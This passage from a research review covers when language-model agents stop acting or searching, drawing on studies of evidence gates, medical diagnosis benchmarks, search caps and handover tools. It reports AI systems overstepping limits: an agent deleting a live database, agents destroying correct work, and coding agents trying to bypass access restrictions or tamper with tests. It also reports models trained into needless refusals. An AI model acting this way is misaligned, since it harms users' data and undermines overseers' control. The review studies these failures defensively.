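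The live runs are better evidence because the agent could respond to a refusal by gathering more evidence. The new system stopped every unsupported ending without reducing the number of supported completions. There were 97 supported completions with the system and 92 without it, a difference too small to show an increase. The system was less reliable at producing supported completions than at preventing unsupported endings, since the agent never reached a supported completion in 35 of the system's 132 runs.

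The system used an average of 0.9 more decision turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds of model time per run than the controller, and cost about a quarter of a US cent more. These figures exclude the work of writing a contract for each kind of task, which would probably be a developer's largest expense. The synthetic tasks had exact answers that a program could recalculate, which many real questions lack. Liu tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model that Google has since superseded.

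The guarantee holds only if the contract includes everything that matters and the software records the evidence accurately. If the contract for the storage volume doesn't mention production, an agent can submit a certificate that meets every requirement and still delete the live database. The hashes reveal changes to the ledger but can't show that its contents were true when they were written. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites a related result, that a record written only by the party under audit can't establish that nothing is missing. The harness should therefore write the ledger, using logs that the agent can't edit.

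### Stopping a search when every claim is covered

An agent can also use a list of required claims to decide when it has searched enough. Roh and Han (2026), in *HALT*, did this for questions that need several facts. For example, to find where a film's director was born, an agent has to find out who directed the film and then where that person was born. HALT lists these claims before searching. After each search, a small model compares every claim with the new sentences and labels the claim matched, partly matched or unmatched. HALT keeps the best label for each claim and stops searching once all are matched.

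Requiring a match for every claim matters, because a rule that stopped after matching any single claim would have stopped after the first search on 42 to 77 per cent of questions, depending on the question set.

Roh and Han tested HALT on about 1,000 questions from each of three sets, with a limit of eight searches. The agent was Qwen2.5-3B, a very small and old model. In one version, the claims came from human annotations of the supporting facts. In the other, a model generated the claims from the question alone, as it would have to in practice.

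| Question set | Searches saved with annotated claims | Accuracy without HALT | Accuracy with HALT and annotated claims | Searches saved with generated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 37% | 18.4% | 19.9% | 17% |
| HotpotQA | 45% | 30.6% | 29.7% | 18% |
| MuSiQue | 20% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 2% |

Statistical tests ruled out a fall in accuracy of more than two percentage points on all three sets with generated claims, but could not rule this out for HotpotQA with annotated claims. The agent was rarely right in the first place, so these results can't show how early stopping would affect a capable one.

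HALT needed fewer searches and less time, but it processed about 5,000 to 8,500 more tokens per question because its small model had to label many sentences. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the average time fell from 47.4 seconds to 40.6 with generated claims and 30.9 with annotated ones.

Much of the saving came about because the agent was weak and used its whole search budget on 78 to 88 per cent of questions. The larger Qwen2.5-7B almost always stopped by itself, and HALT with annotated claims saved only 6 to 9 per cent of its searches.

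For this larger model, HALT was more useful for setting a minimum of evidence. By HALT's measure, the agent had stopped before covering every claim on 51 to 79 per cent of questions. Roh and Han made it continue on those questions until it covered the claims or reached the limit of eight searches. On the HotpotQA questions where it had stopped early, accuracy rose from 16.2 to 32.3 per cent. Using all eight searches every time gave 31.1 per cent, so searching further after full coverage did not help. Across all questions, accuracy rose by 2.7 to 8.2 points with annotated claims, and by nearly as much with generated ones.

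The judgement of coverage can be wrong. When Roh and Han replaced each question's claims with those of another question, HALT still found all of them covered for 19.6 per cent of HotpotQA questions. HALT stopped the search less often when the agent searched all of Wikipedia instead of a small collection that was sure to contain the answer, doing so on only 6.4 per cent of HotpotQA questions. The agent was right on 39 per cent of those, compared with 11 per cent overall, but the number of searches fell by only 4 per cent.

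### Easy cases and high stakes

The main objection to a fixed minimum is that it wastes effort on easy cases. Suppose the storage agent's starting odds of 9 to 1 were correct. Under its threshold, the agent could delete the volume after two clear reports, but a minimum of four makes it run two more checks. The third check is still worth 0.348, because a sign of use would lower the odds to 36 to 1 and the agent would leave the volume alone. The fourth is worth nothing on its own, because the agent would delete the volume whatever the result.

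If the owner confirms in writing that nobody needs the volume, that one report might have a ratio of 1,000, and searching four logs afterwards would be pointless. The formula uses the strongest ratio available, so it gives a minimum of one report here, but a rule that requires four checks would still make the agent do more. The developer can fix such a rule by accepting alternatives, as Khosravi and Huo did, so that the agent needs either the owner's confirmation or four clear reports.

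The developer can also set a higher minimum when a mistake would do more harm. The losses determine the required odds, and the formula converts those odds into a number of checks.

| Consequence of a wrong deletion | Required odds | Minimum checks from even odds | Minimum checks from 1 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than keeping an unused volume | 1 to 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Reversible for 48 hours, with nine in ten mistakes noticed | 10.8 to 1 | 2 | 4 |
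| Permanent, with a loss of 99 | 99 to 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Permanent, with a loss of 990 | 990 to 1 | 5 | 7 |

This works only if the stakes are classified correctly. An agent that misjudged them as badly as the one at PocketOS did would choose too low a minimum. The harness, rather than the agent, should set the minimum, based on what the command could do with the agent's credentials. A delete command sent with a token that works on every environment belongs in the strictest category, whatever the agent believes about the volume.

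Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested a minimum evidence requirement that applied only to destructive actions. In each task, an agent had correct work when a message, file or other signal wrongly indicated that the work had caused a fault. The agent could not get the facts needed to settle the matter, so it should have kept the work and asked for evidence. Fourteen models damaged the work in 12.5 to 60 per cent of runs.

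The researchers then tested two ways of requiring a minimum of evidence, using GPT-5.6 Sol (since superseded) and MiniMax-M3. One was a written instruction to present new, checkable evidence before any rollback, deletion or reversal of verified work. The other was a gate in the harness that blocked these actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed a second time. The share of runs with damage fell from 41.9 per cent to 13.2 per cent with the instruction and 11.9 per cent with the gate. Neither restricted the agents' reading or searching.

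Every accusation in these tasks was false, so an agent that refused to change anything would have scored perfectly. Mao and colleagues therefore measured the benefit of the minimum but not how often it would block a justified change. A developer can estimate that by applying the minimum to past deletions that turned out to be correct and counting how many it would have blocked.

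## Stopping too soon: premature commitment in language-model agents

In the tests by Mao and colleagues, the agents could never get the facts they needed, so whenever they damaged correct work, they had acted too soon. Most tasks are harder to judge, because the outcome alone doesn't reveal whether an agent stopped too soon. Suppose the storage agent starts at even odds and deletes a volume as soon as one check comes back clear. Four out of five of these hasty deletions will be correct, so they will look like good decisions. If the agent waits for four clear reports in a row, it will still delete one volume in use for every 256 unused ones, but those mistakes won't be the result of stopping too soon.

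To measure premature commitment, researchers need to know when the evidence became sufficient. Feng and colleagues established this by marking the decisive finding in each medical case. Researchers can instead use cases in which the evidence is never sufficient, so any commitment is premature.

### Medical questions with the right answer removed

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from half of 990 multiple-choice medical questions. About half of the questions came from MedQA, based on American licensing exams, and the rest from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. They told five models to select the best answer, or to abstain if no option was appropriate, then repeated the test with a stricter instruction to abstain unless highly confident that one option was clearly correct.

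The models also replied to 861 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health questions with marking criteria written by physicians, and to 191 requests that physicians designed to provoke unsafe answers. Here the added instruction was to recommend immediate care in possible emergencies and to express uncertainty when information was missing.

Each cell below shows how often a model committed when it should have held back, first without the added instruction and then with it. Newer models have replaced all five of the models tested.

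| Model | AfriMed-QA, right answer removed | MedQA, right answer removed | Adversarial requests | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68% → 47% | 64% → 42% | 74% → 54% | 21% → 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82% → 66% | 81% → 65% | 59% → 51% | 25% → 19% |
| Grok 3 | 73% → 34% | 75% → 29% | 90% → 76% | 24% → 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% → 45% | 55% → 48% | 77% → 62% | 34% → 28% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74% → 48% | 78% → 53% | 91% → 82% | 45% → 38% |

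On the multiple-choice questions, the stricter instruction cut the average rate from about 70 to 48 per cent. Grok 3 improved most, but it also got fewer of the intact questions right. The other four models' accuracy on the intact questions fell by an average of only one percentage point.

These questions test whether a model will withhold an answer, which is only part of knowing when to stop. The models had no way to look for more evidence. Some may also have taken "select the best answer" as a reason to pick the least bad option.

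The HealthBench results suggest that models respond to signs of danger more reliably than to missing information. When physicians judged that a question needed more context but saw no sign of danger, the models answered without asking for that context 73 to 96 per cent of the time. When a question suggested a possible emergency, the models failed to respond with enough urgency only 5 to 36 per cent of the time. Part of this gap comes from the marking, because Handler and colleagues required a clarifying question in the low-risk cases and a recommendation to seek care in the urgent ones. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for agents that misjudge the stakes, as the one at PocketOS did, because they will treat their riskiest actions as routine.

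The adversarial requests mix premature commitment with obedience. In one, a user asked for notes to discharge a five-year-old from the emergency department with oral antibiotics, despite clear signs of appendicitis. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan. They already had enough evidence to see that it was unsafe, so more information would not necessarily have helped. GPT-5.4, one of the models under test, produced the main scores for the open-ended replies, although a second model's judgements agreed with them fairly well.

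### Psychiatric notes revealed section by section

In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) let models request more information before making a diagnosis. Their benchmark, Safe-Psych, contains 1,048 notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania, translated into English. Each note has three to five sections, starting with the patient's symptoms on arrival, followed by history and examinations. Two psychiatrists independently marked the earliest section at which a diagnosis became justified, or judged the whole note insufficient. When both judged a note sufficient, they chose the same section 94 per cent of the time.

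Each model started with the first section of a case. It could then request the next section or give a diagnosis, which ended the case. The nine models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral 3.1 24B, Qwen3-32B, two sizes of Gemma 3, and two medical models, MedGemma-27B and Med42-v2-8B. Several are small, and newer models have replaced the leading ones.

When the researchers simply asked for a diagnosis, the models made most of their diagnoses before the section that the psychiatrists had marked. In cases where the psychiatrists would have wanted more than the first section, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral asked for more over half the time, GPT-5.4 about a quarter of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Med42 less than a tenth of the time. Premature diagnoses were less accurate than those made on time.

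The design probably exaggerates the models' tendency to commit too soon. The researchers requested a diagnosis at every step and told the models that more information might arrive, but not that a diagnosis would end the case. A model could reasonably have offered a provisional diagnosis, but the scoring treated it as final unless the model also requested specific information.

The psychiatrists' labels have the opposite effect. The psychiatrists marked the earliest sufficient section after reading the whole note, which may have made the early sections seem more informative than they were. Diagnoses that are premature by this lenient standard would probably also be premature by a stricter one.

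When the researchers told the models to diagnose only with sufficient evidence and otherwise to ask, the models made fewer premature diagnoses and more timely ones. But they also failed to diagnose many patients they should have diagnosed. The same trade-off appeared when the researchers gave the models the whole note at once and allowed them to abstain. Presacan and colleagues repeated this test five times for four of the models. The last column, calculated from their averages, is the likelihood ratio of a decision to diagnose as evidence that the note is sufficient.

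| Model | Insufficient notes diagnosed anyway | Sufficient notes left undiagnosed | Likelihood ratio of a decision to diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med42-v2-8B | 91.6% | 4.8% | 1.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1% | 14.5% | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.0% | 20.7% | 1.15 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 24.0% | 58.3% | 1.74 |

Mistral looks much more careful than GPT-5.4 in the first column, but mainly because it declined to diagnose most notes, whether sufficient or insufficient. For all four models, a decision to diagnose was weak evidence that the note was sufficient. By comparison, a single clear report on the storage volume has a ratio of 4. Psychiatrists judged only about 9 per cent of notes insufficient, so the figures in the first column are based on few cases.

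Longer reasoning didn't solve the problem. In the section-by-section test, Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed 24.2 per cent of insufficient cases with no written reasoning, 18.9 per cent with up to 128 tokens of reasoning, and 23.2 per cent with up to 2,048. Even with the 2,048-token limit, it abstained on 71 per cent of the sufficient cases.

### Chest pain, with a price on every test

In a hospital, a doctor chooses which tests to order, and each test costs money and takes time. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment with these features, built from 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain at a hospital in Boston. An agent starts with the patient's history and the record made on arrival. It can then order tests, such as an ECG for $15, a blood draw for $45 or a CT scan of the chest arteries for $281, and it receives the patient's real results. The agent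 decides when to diagnose, within a limit of 20 steps.

The researchers tested ten open-weight models on 400 of these visits. Seven were general models (four Qwen models, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 4 Scout and gpt-oss-20b) and three were medical ones (MedGemma-27B, Hulu-Med-30A3 and Lingshu-32B). They ranged from very small, at 4 billion parameters, to 109 billion. The best, Qwen3.8-27B, was correct about half the time and spent a median of only $105. In 139 visits the patient had a condition that needed immediate treatment, such as a heart attack or a blood clot in the lungs. The models missed between 24 and 45 per cent of these.

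An agent could miss an emergency because it stopped too soon, ordered the wrong tests or misread the results. To separate these causes, Wu and colleagues also gave each model the patient's whole record at once. In 45 per cent of the failures, the same model failed with the whole record too, so more testing would probably not have helped. Better choices about testing and stopping could have prevented, at an upper estimate, the other 55 per cent.

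In one of those failures, a dialysis patient's level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, was 39 times the upper limit of normal. Qwen3.8-27B attributed this to kidney disease, which can also raise troponin. It noted that a further rise would settle the question, but it diagnosed chest pain unrelated to the heart after spending $93, without repeating the $45 test. The patient had had a heart attack, which the same model diagnosed when given the full record.

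The agent's instructions may have contributed. They told it to work efficiently and specifically warned against diagnosing a heart attack from a mildly raised troponin in a patient with kidney failure. An agent told to work efficiently may stop early because it is doing what its developer asked.

The researchers saw the same pattern in other cases. When agents missed a heart attack, they had typically looked at about one troponin result when three were available. They also took one normal result as ruling out heart trouble and never ordered the scan that would have revealed a clot or a torn aorta.

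The number of tests an agent orders is a poor guide to whether it has stopped too soon. Lingshu-32B opened 75 per cent of the kinds of evidence available and had the lowest average score, while Qwen3.8-27B opened 52 per cent and had the highest. Four emergency physicians in China also found these cases difficult, missing 34 per cent of the emergencies in the 307 visits that remained after the researchers removed hurried submissions, compared with 25 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B. The comparison is rough because the physicians were reading machine-translated records in an unfamiliar program.

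### Whether an agent has settled, and whether it is right

A developer would ideally detect premature commitment during a run, before the agent acts. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for a sign of it in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally while processing text. They ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for facts. They measured how similar the hidden states were after the fourth step across the ten runs of each question, and compared this with how much the runs varied in length.

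Questions with more similar hidden states had more consistent runs, with a correlation of −0.35 between similarity and variation. The relationship is modest, with similarity accounting for about 12 per cent of the differences in variation. It also appeared in two other models, Qwen 2.5 72B and Phi-3 14B, and on a second set of questions, though all three models are now old.

Much of the relationship between hidden states and consistency arises because runs that retrieve the same documents tend to have similar hidden states and behave alike. Overlap in the retrieved documents predicted consistency better than hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta controlled for this overlap, hidden states did not detectably improve the prediction. The relationship was also absent on the harder half of the questions, where a warning would be most useful.

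Similarity also did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.90 on questions the model usually got right and 0.93 on questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A harness that let an agent act whenever its runs agreed would therefore let it act on some consistent mistakes.

Mehta and Datta made stronger claims in the first abstract of *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, from June 2026. They began by describing agents that settle on one interpretation early and then defend it, and they presented similarity as an early diagnostic. They acknowledged that similarity doesn't track correctness, but they did not mention the shared evidence or the failure on hard questions. In the revised version, they conclude that the measure detects stability and cannot by itself show that an agent committed too soon.

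After the agent's third step, they also told it to commit to a strategy. Its runs varied 28 per cent less than with neutral text of the same length, but its accuracy did not improve. The reduction was smaller when compared with adding no text, and it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Why agents commit too soon

One proposed cause of premature commitment is that training rewards models for finishing. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning with a reward that depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful search. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with puzzles whose rules let a program calculate exactly which answers the evidence still allowed.

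In one puzzle, an agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder. If it has lifted two of four cups without finding the cylinder, a guess will be right half the time, while lifting one more cup will show where the cylinder is. Even a reward based only on the final answer favours lifting another cup, because a nearly certain answer has a higher expected reward than a guess. But half of the guesses still earn the full reward, so training reinforces them along with the careful searches.

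On one set of puzzles, untrained versions of three vision-language models gave 64 to 97 per cent of their answers before they had sufficient evidence. The researchers had some of the models list the answers they still considered possible before each action. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the list still contained several answers, the models committed to one 3 to 68 per cent of the time. So part of the problem is that models sometimes commit to an answer even after writing down that others are possible. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents* describes a related failure, in which agents recognise that they need a tool but don't call it.

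Further training that rewarded the final answer made the models less accurate on average. Sin and colleagues then rewarded each step according to the evidence. When two cups were still possible, lifting another cup scored about 0 and guessing scored about −7, whether or not the guess was right. After this training, the share of episodes in which the models answered with sufficient evidence rose from 8 to 51 per cent on one benchmark, from 0.4 to 12 per cent on a second and from 36 to 74 per cent on a third. The models were no better at using a given amount of evidence, so the gain in accuracy came from gathering more of it before answering.

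This is good evidence that rewards affect when an agent stops, and that rewarding only the final answer doesn't keep it from stopping too soon. It doesn't establish what originally caused the models to stop too soon, because they were already doing so when the experiment began.

A related explanation is that training gives models no reason to ask for help or admit ignorance. Suppose a correct answer earns r, "I don't know" earns b and a wrong answer earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right gains more on average by answering when

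$$pr > b, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{b}{r}$$

If "I don't know" earns no reward, the threshold is zero, and even a wild guess is worth making. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, varied these rewards while training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small, old model, on school mathematics. When the reward for "I don't know" was too high, the model ended up declining at least 80 per cent of the problems. This never happened when attempting a problem initially earned more on average than declining. The reward for declining therefore works much like a threshold, and setting it too high replaces guessing with needless refusals.

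The model in that experiment could only answer or decline, so the result doesn't show how to train an agent to ask good questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) comes closer. On unanswerable questions, its reward gives partial credit for abstaining and a further 0.7 for correctly identifying the missing information. It also penalises a model for declining a question it could have answered. In the psychiatric results, models that rarely asked for information did so more often once the researchers told them to. They were evidently able to ask, which is consistent with training not having encouraged them to, but doesn't prove that this was the reason.

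Another proposed cause is that an agent's early reading of the evidence steers everything it does afterwards. Feng and colleagues found some support for this when they changed the order of medical findings and got different outcomes. *CAVEAT* (2026) gives examples from 23 online shopping runs in which an agent found the best product but rejected it because it had misread, forgotten or misjudged an important fact, most often by confusing the list price with the price the customer would pay. Another attempt succeeded in 13 of the 19 combinations of model, task and condition that these runs covered, so the agents could often handle the fact correctly but didn't do so reliably. A seller could exploit this by showing an attractive price early and the full price only on a later page.

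Convincing presentation can also lead agents to commit too soon. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* gave 12 models invented evidence on a question whose answer could not be predicted. As the evidence became more elaborate, the share of runs in which the models committed rose from 6.5 to 54 per cent.

These experiments show that early or impressive evidence can change an agent's decision, but they provide less evidence about whether it changes what the agent looks for next. Feng and colleagues' models received findings in a fixed order and did not choose their own searches, and Mehta and Datta never observed an agent rejecting evidence that should have changed its mind. A direct test would give agents different first results, let them search freely, and record whether they then avoided sources that could prove them wrong.

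### Giving agents permission to quit

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tried the simple remedy of telling agents that they could quit. The agents were given 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a test in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts and door locks. The users' instructions are harmless but leave out something important. In one task, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

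The researchers compared three sets of instructions. The basic version didn't mention quitting. Another said the agent could quit at any time. The most detailed version said it must quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely, unless it could get that information safely. In the Bitcoin task, an agent with the basic instructions sent the money to the first address. An agent with permission to quit noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. An agent with the detailed instructions stopped and asked which address was right.

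Another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Across 12 models, the detailed instructions raised safety by an average of 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Simple permission to quit raised safety by only 0.17. The table shows five of the 12 models. Newer models have superseded all five.

| Model | Safety, basic → detailed | Helpfulness, basic → detailed | Tasks quit with detailed instructions |
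|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 → 2.23 | 1.06 → 1.05 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 → 1.87 | 1.18 → 0.87 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 → 1.15 | 1.07 → 1.13 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 → 2.13 | 1.98 → 1.92 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.79 → 0.83 | 1% |

The results behind this average differed greatly between models. The six commercial models gained 0.64 in safety and lost 0.10 in helpfulness. Safety improved much less in the open-weight models, most of which hardly ever quit. GPT-5 had the highest safety score with the basic instructions and seldom quit even with the detailed ones, so a low rate of quitting isn't always a bad sign.

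The small loss in helpfulness is less reassuring than it looks, because the scoring rewards quitting. An agent that quits a risky, ambiguous task to ask for clarification gets 2 out of 3 for helpfulness and up to 3 for safety. If the scoring model classified every task as risky and ambiguous, an agent that immediately quit all 144 would score higher than every model in the study on both measures. Bonagiri and colleagues show that clear instructions can stop many agents from acting on a guess. To find out how much useful work those instructions prevent, a developer would also need to test the agents on tasks they could safely finish.

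## Stopping too late, and whether instructions or software prevent it

An agent can also keep investigating after it has enough evidence to stop. Suppose the storage agent's first check finds a sign of use, which puts the odds that the volume is unused at 1 to 4. Leaving the volume alone now has an expected loss of 0.2. Further checks could reduce that loss by at most 0.2, but each adds 0.05, so four would cancel any possible benefit and more than four would leave the agent worse off than stopping now.

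### Searches that don't change the answer

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, measured unnecessary searches in question answering. When a model answered correctly, they removed its searches one at a time, starting from the last, to find the fewest that still led to a correct answer. Six models needed an average of 0.36 searches per question but made 0.62, about 70 per cent more, or roughly one extra search for every four questions. The six included GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and Kimi K2, and newer models have superseded them all.

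The 70 per cent figure overstates how many searches the models could have avoided, because nobody can know the smallest number needed until the answer has been found. If the storage agent deleted an unused volume without checking it, the deletion would still be correct, so by this measure all its checks on unused volumes would be unnecessary.

A fairer test is to vary the cap and see what the extra searches achieve. Xie and colleagues did this with o4-mini. Half of their questions had no answer because they concerned future events, rested on a false premise or left out something essential, so the correct response was to decline.

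| Cap on searches | Correct responses | Cost per correct response, in equivalent output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 9 | 60.8% | 7,490 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

Beyond three searches, the model used more resources without any benefit. It also declined to answer fewer of the unanswerable questions, 46.3 per cent with a cap of 19 searches compared with 52.3 per cent with no searches. Only 13 to 22 per cent of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Models declined 89 to 99 per cent of the time when all of the documents indicated this, but 16 to 20 per cent of the time when all of them seemed to support an answer.

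Instructions helped somewhat. Xie and colleagues tried telling the models they could decline, showing them examples, and having them first judge whether the question had an answer. Correct refusals rose from about 50 per cent to between 60 and 63 per cent, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two percentage points. The cost per correct response fell by 9 to 24 per cent.

### Forecasting failure

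An agent would waste less if it could tell when it was going to fail. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this on box-pushing puzzles, web-style searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They replayed finished runs to the models that had produced them and asked after each turn how much more of the budget the task would take. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B, all since superseded.

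On every kind of task, every model underestimated how much more budget it would need more often than it overestimated. In runs that eventually failed, the models were still predicting success more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. Most of the change in their predictions came in the last fifth of the run. Skill at a task correlated only weakly with skill at forecasting (about 0.35).

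Late warnings still have some value. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if a harness had ended each run the first time the model declared the task impossible. Depending on the model, this would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. It would have caught only 37 to 58 per cent of the failed runs. The savings also don't account for the tokens used to ask for a forecast every turn, which could be considerable in a long run.

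### Coding agents that need outside help

Sometimes an agent doesn't need a forecast because it has already found that it can't finish the task alone. The completion certificates described earlier can stop an agent from finishing without evidence, but they can't make it give up when the evidence is unavailable.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called ImpasseBench to test whether agents stop when they should. They took 102 software repair tasks and added twelve kinds of obstacle, such as a source file the agent couldn't edit, a missing package, or a service that failed twice and then recovered. Six of the twelve required outside help. The others cleared on a retry, prevented testing but not repair, or were bug reports about something that already worked.

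For each obstacle that didn't clear by itself, the researchers wrote down what evidence would be enough to identify it. With an uneditable file, for example, the agent had to see its edit fail and then either learn that an administrator owned the file or be refused when it tried to change the permissions. An ordinary program applied these rules to the logs and found the step at which each agent had enough evidence. Agents had 80 steps and typically had enough evidence after seven or eight.

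The experiment covered eight model configurations and 19,371 runs. When the task required outside help, agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6 per cent of runs, yet used up the whole budget in 33.5 per cent. They could have ended the run at any time by submitting their work as unverified and explaining why.

Chen and colleagues then added a tool for handing the task over to a person, with instructions on when to use it. They compared matched runs with and without the tool, using only pairs in which the agent had sufficient evidence both times. With the tool, the share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent, and the average number of tool calls after the marked step fell from 38.9 to 17.5. Agents reached that step no sooner with the tool, so the improvement came from what they did once they had the evidence.

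| Model | Runs that used the whole budget, without the tool → with it | Runs handed over when the tool was available |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% → 26% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% → 14% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49% → 12% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% → 1% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% → 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% → 0% | 94% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | under 1% → under 1% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | under 1% → 0% | 20% |

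Four models accounted for nearly all of the fall in exhausted budgets. The two GPT-5.6 models already stopped on their own, though the tool made them stop sooner. The Qwen models usually submitted unverified work, and the smaller one largely ignored the tool. Newer models have replaced most of the eight tested. The experiment can't separate the tool's effect from that of its instructions, so the instructions alone might have produced much of the improvement.

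Some agents that met an obstacle tried to get around access restrictions or interfere with the tests. In the matched runs, every attempt that Chen and colleagues detected came after the marked step. The share of runs with at least one detected attempt fell from 3.9 to 0.7 per cent with the tool, perhaps partly because shorter runs leave less time for such attempts.

The tool also led to some premature handovers. When the service failed twice and then recovered, agents gave up without leaving a repair in place in ten of 816 runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra. Acting as judge, Terra rated 74 per cent of the handover notes sufficient for the recipient to act on. Most of the rest didn't fully explain what the agent had already done or tested. Terra rated its own notes higher than any other model's, which may reflect some bias even though it couldn't see who had written them.

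The researchers tried a reminder on 102 other repair tasks with Qwen3-Coder 30B, which rarely used the tool. The harness checked the tool results for telling combinations of errors. When it found one, it prompted the agent to review what work was still possible and gave it a partly completed handover note. The agent could still carry on. If it handed the task over, a script removed the obstacle and the agent resumed.

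Handovers rose from 16.3 to 42.5 per cent of runs, and completed repairs from 7.6 to 21.8 per cent. On tasks without obstacles, the success rate hardly changed. Of the 72 additional repairs, 63 involved two obstacles that blocked access to source files and produced easily interpreted errors. The harness gave no reminders about lost connections, because a few connection errors look the same whether the outage is brief or permanent.

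### A search tool that stops working

An agent may keep going because it hasn't noticed that it is making no progress, or it may have noticed and kept going anyway. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these explanations by recording agents' judgments and actions independently.

Each agent answered questions with a search tool that covered ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. It could take up to eight actions per question, including giving the answer. The researchers made the tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. The tool failed throughout some runs, recovered after one, two or three results in others, began to fail at the third result in others, and always worked in the rest. An agent would therefore do badly if it always gave up quickly or never gave up.

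After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the latest result was useful or useless. They discarded the copy so the question couldn't influence the run. The seven agents were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1, an older 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to search. The open models are small, and newer models have replaced both Claude models.

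Agents called the failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time wherever the researchers recorded their judgments. But after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7 per cent of questions and searched until their budget ran out on the rest. Search-R1 answered 18 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 did better, but it still ran out of actions on 45 per cent of the questions where a rule to stop after five useless results would have applied.

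Stopping would often have led to a correct answer, because the agents could answer from memory. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached five useless results on 284 questions and answered only one of those questions on its own. When the harness made it answer at that point, it was right on 114.

Overoptimism about further searching doesn't fully explain late stopping either. The researchers asked three of the small models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama's estimates favoured answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them. The late stopping was partly excusable, though, because the basic instructions didn't mention the budget or the fact that an unanswered question counted as wrong.

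### Stopping on evidence or by the clock

An agent may answer more often after five useless results than after two even if the evidence has no effect on when it stops. If a tool fails from the start, the fifth useless result is also the fifth step, so an agent that always answers at its sixth action would produce the same pattern.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compared runs at the same step. In one group, the agent had judged every result so far useless. In the other, it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. The time-matched contrast is the difference between the two groups:

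$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful})$$

They averaged this over decisions made after three to six results and excluded the final action, when every agent has a reason to answer.

An agent that always answers after its fifth result does so in both groups, so its contrast is zero. An agent that answers only after five useless results in a row continues in both groups after three or four results, a difference of 0. After the fifth result, it answers in the first group and continues in the second, a difference of 1. Its average difference is therefore positive but well below 1, and in a simulation it was 0.38.

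A negative contrast means the agent answers more readily when it has found something useful, which can be sensible. The researchers checked for this with a second analysis that controlled for earlier useful results. In the three smallest general models, each further useless result still barely changed the chance of answering.

### Telling the agent and enforcing the rule

Zhang and colleagues next tried several ways of getting agents to stop. Each table cell gives the average success rate across the six failure patterns, followed by the time-matched contrast.

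| What the agent was given | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 19.2% / −0.11 | 26.3% / −0.02 | 44.8% / −0.06 | 50.9% / −0.07 |
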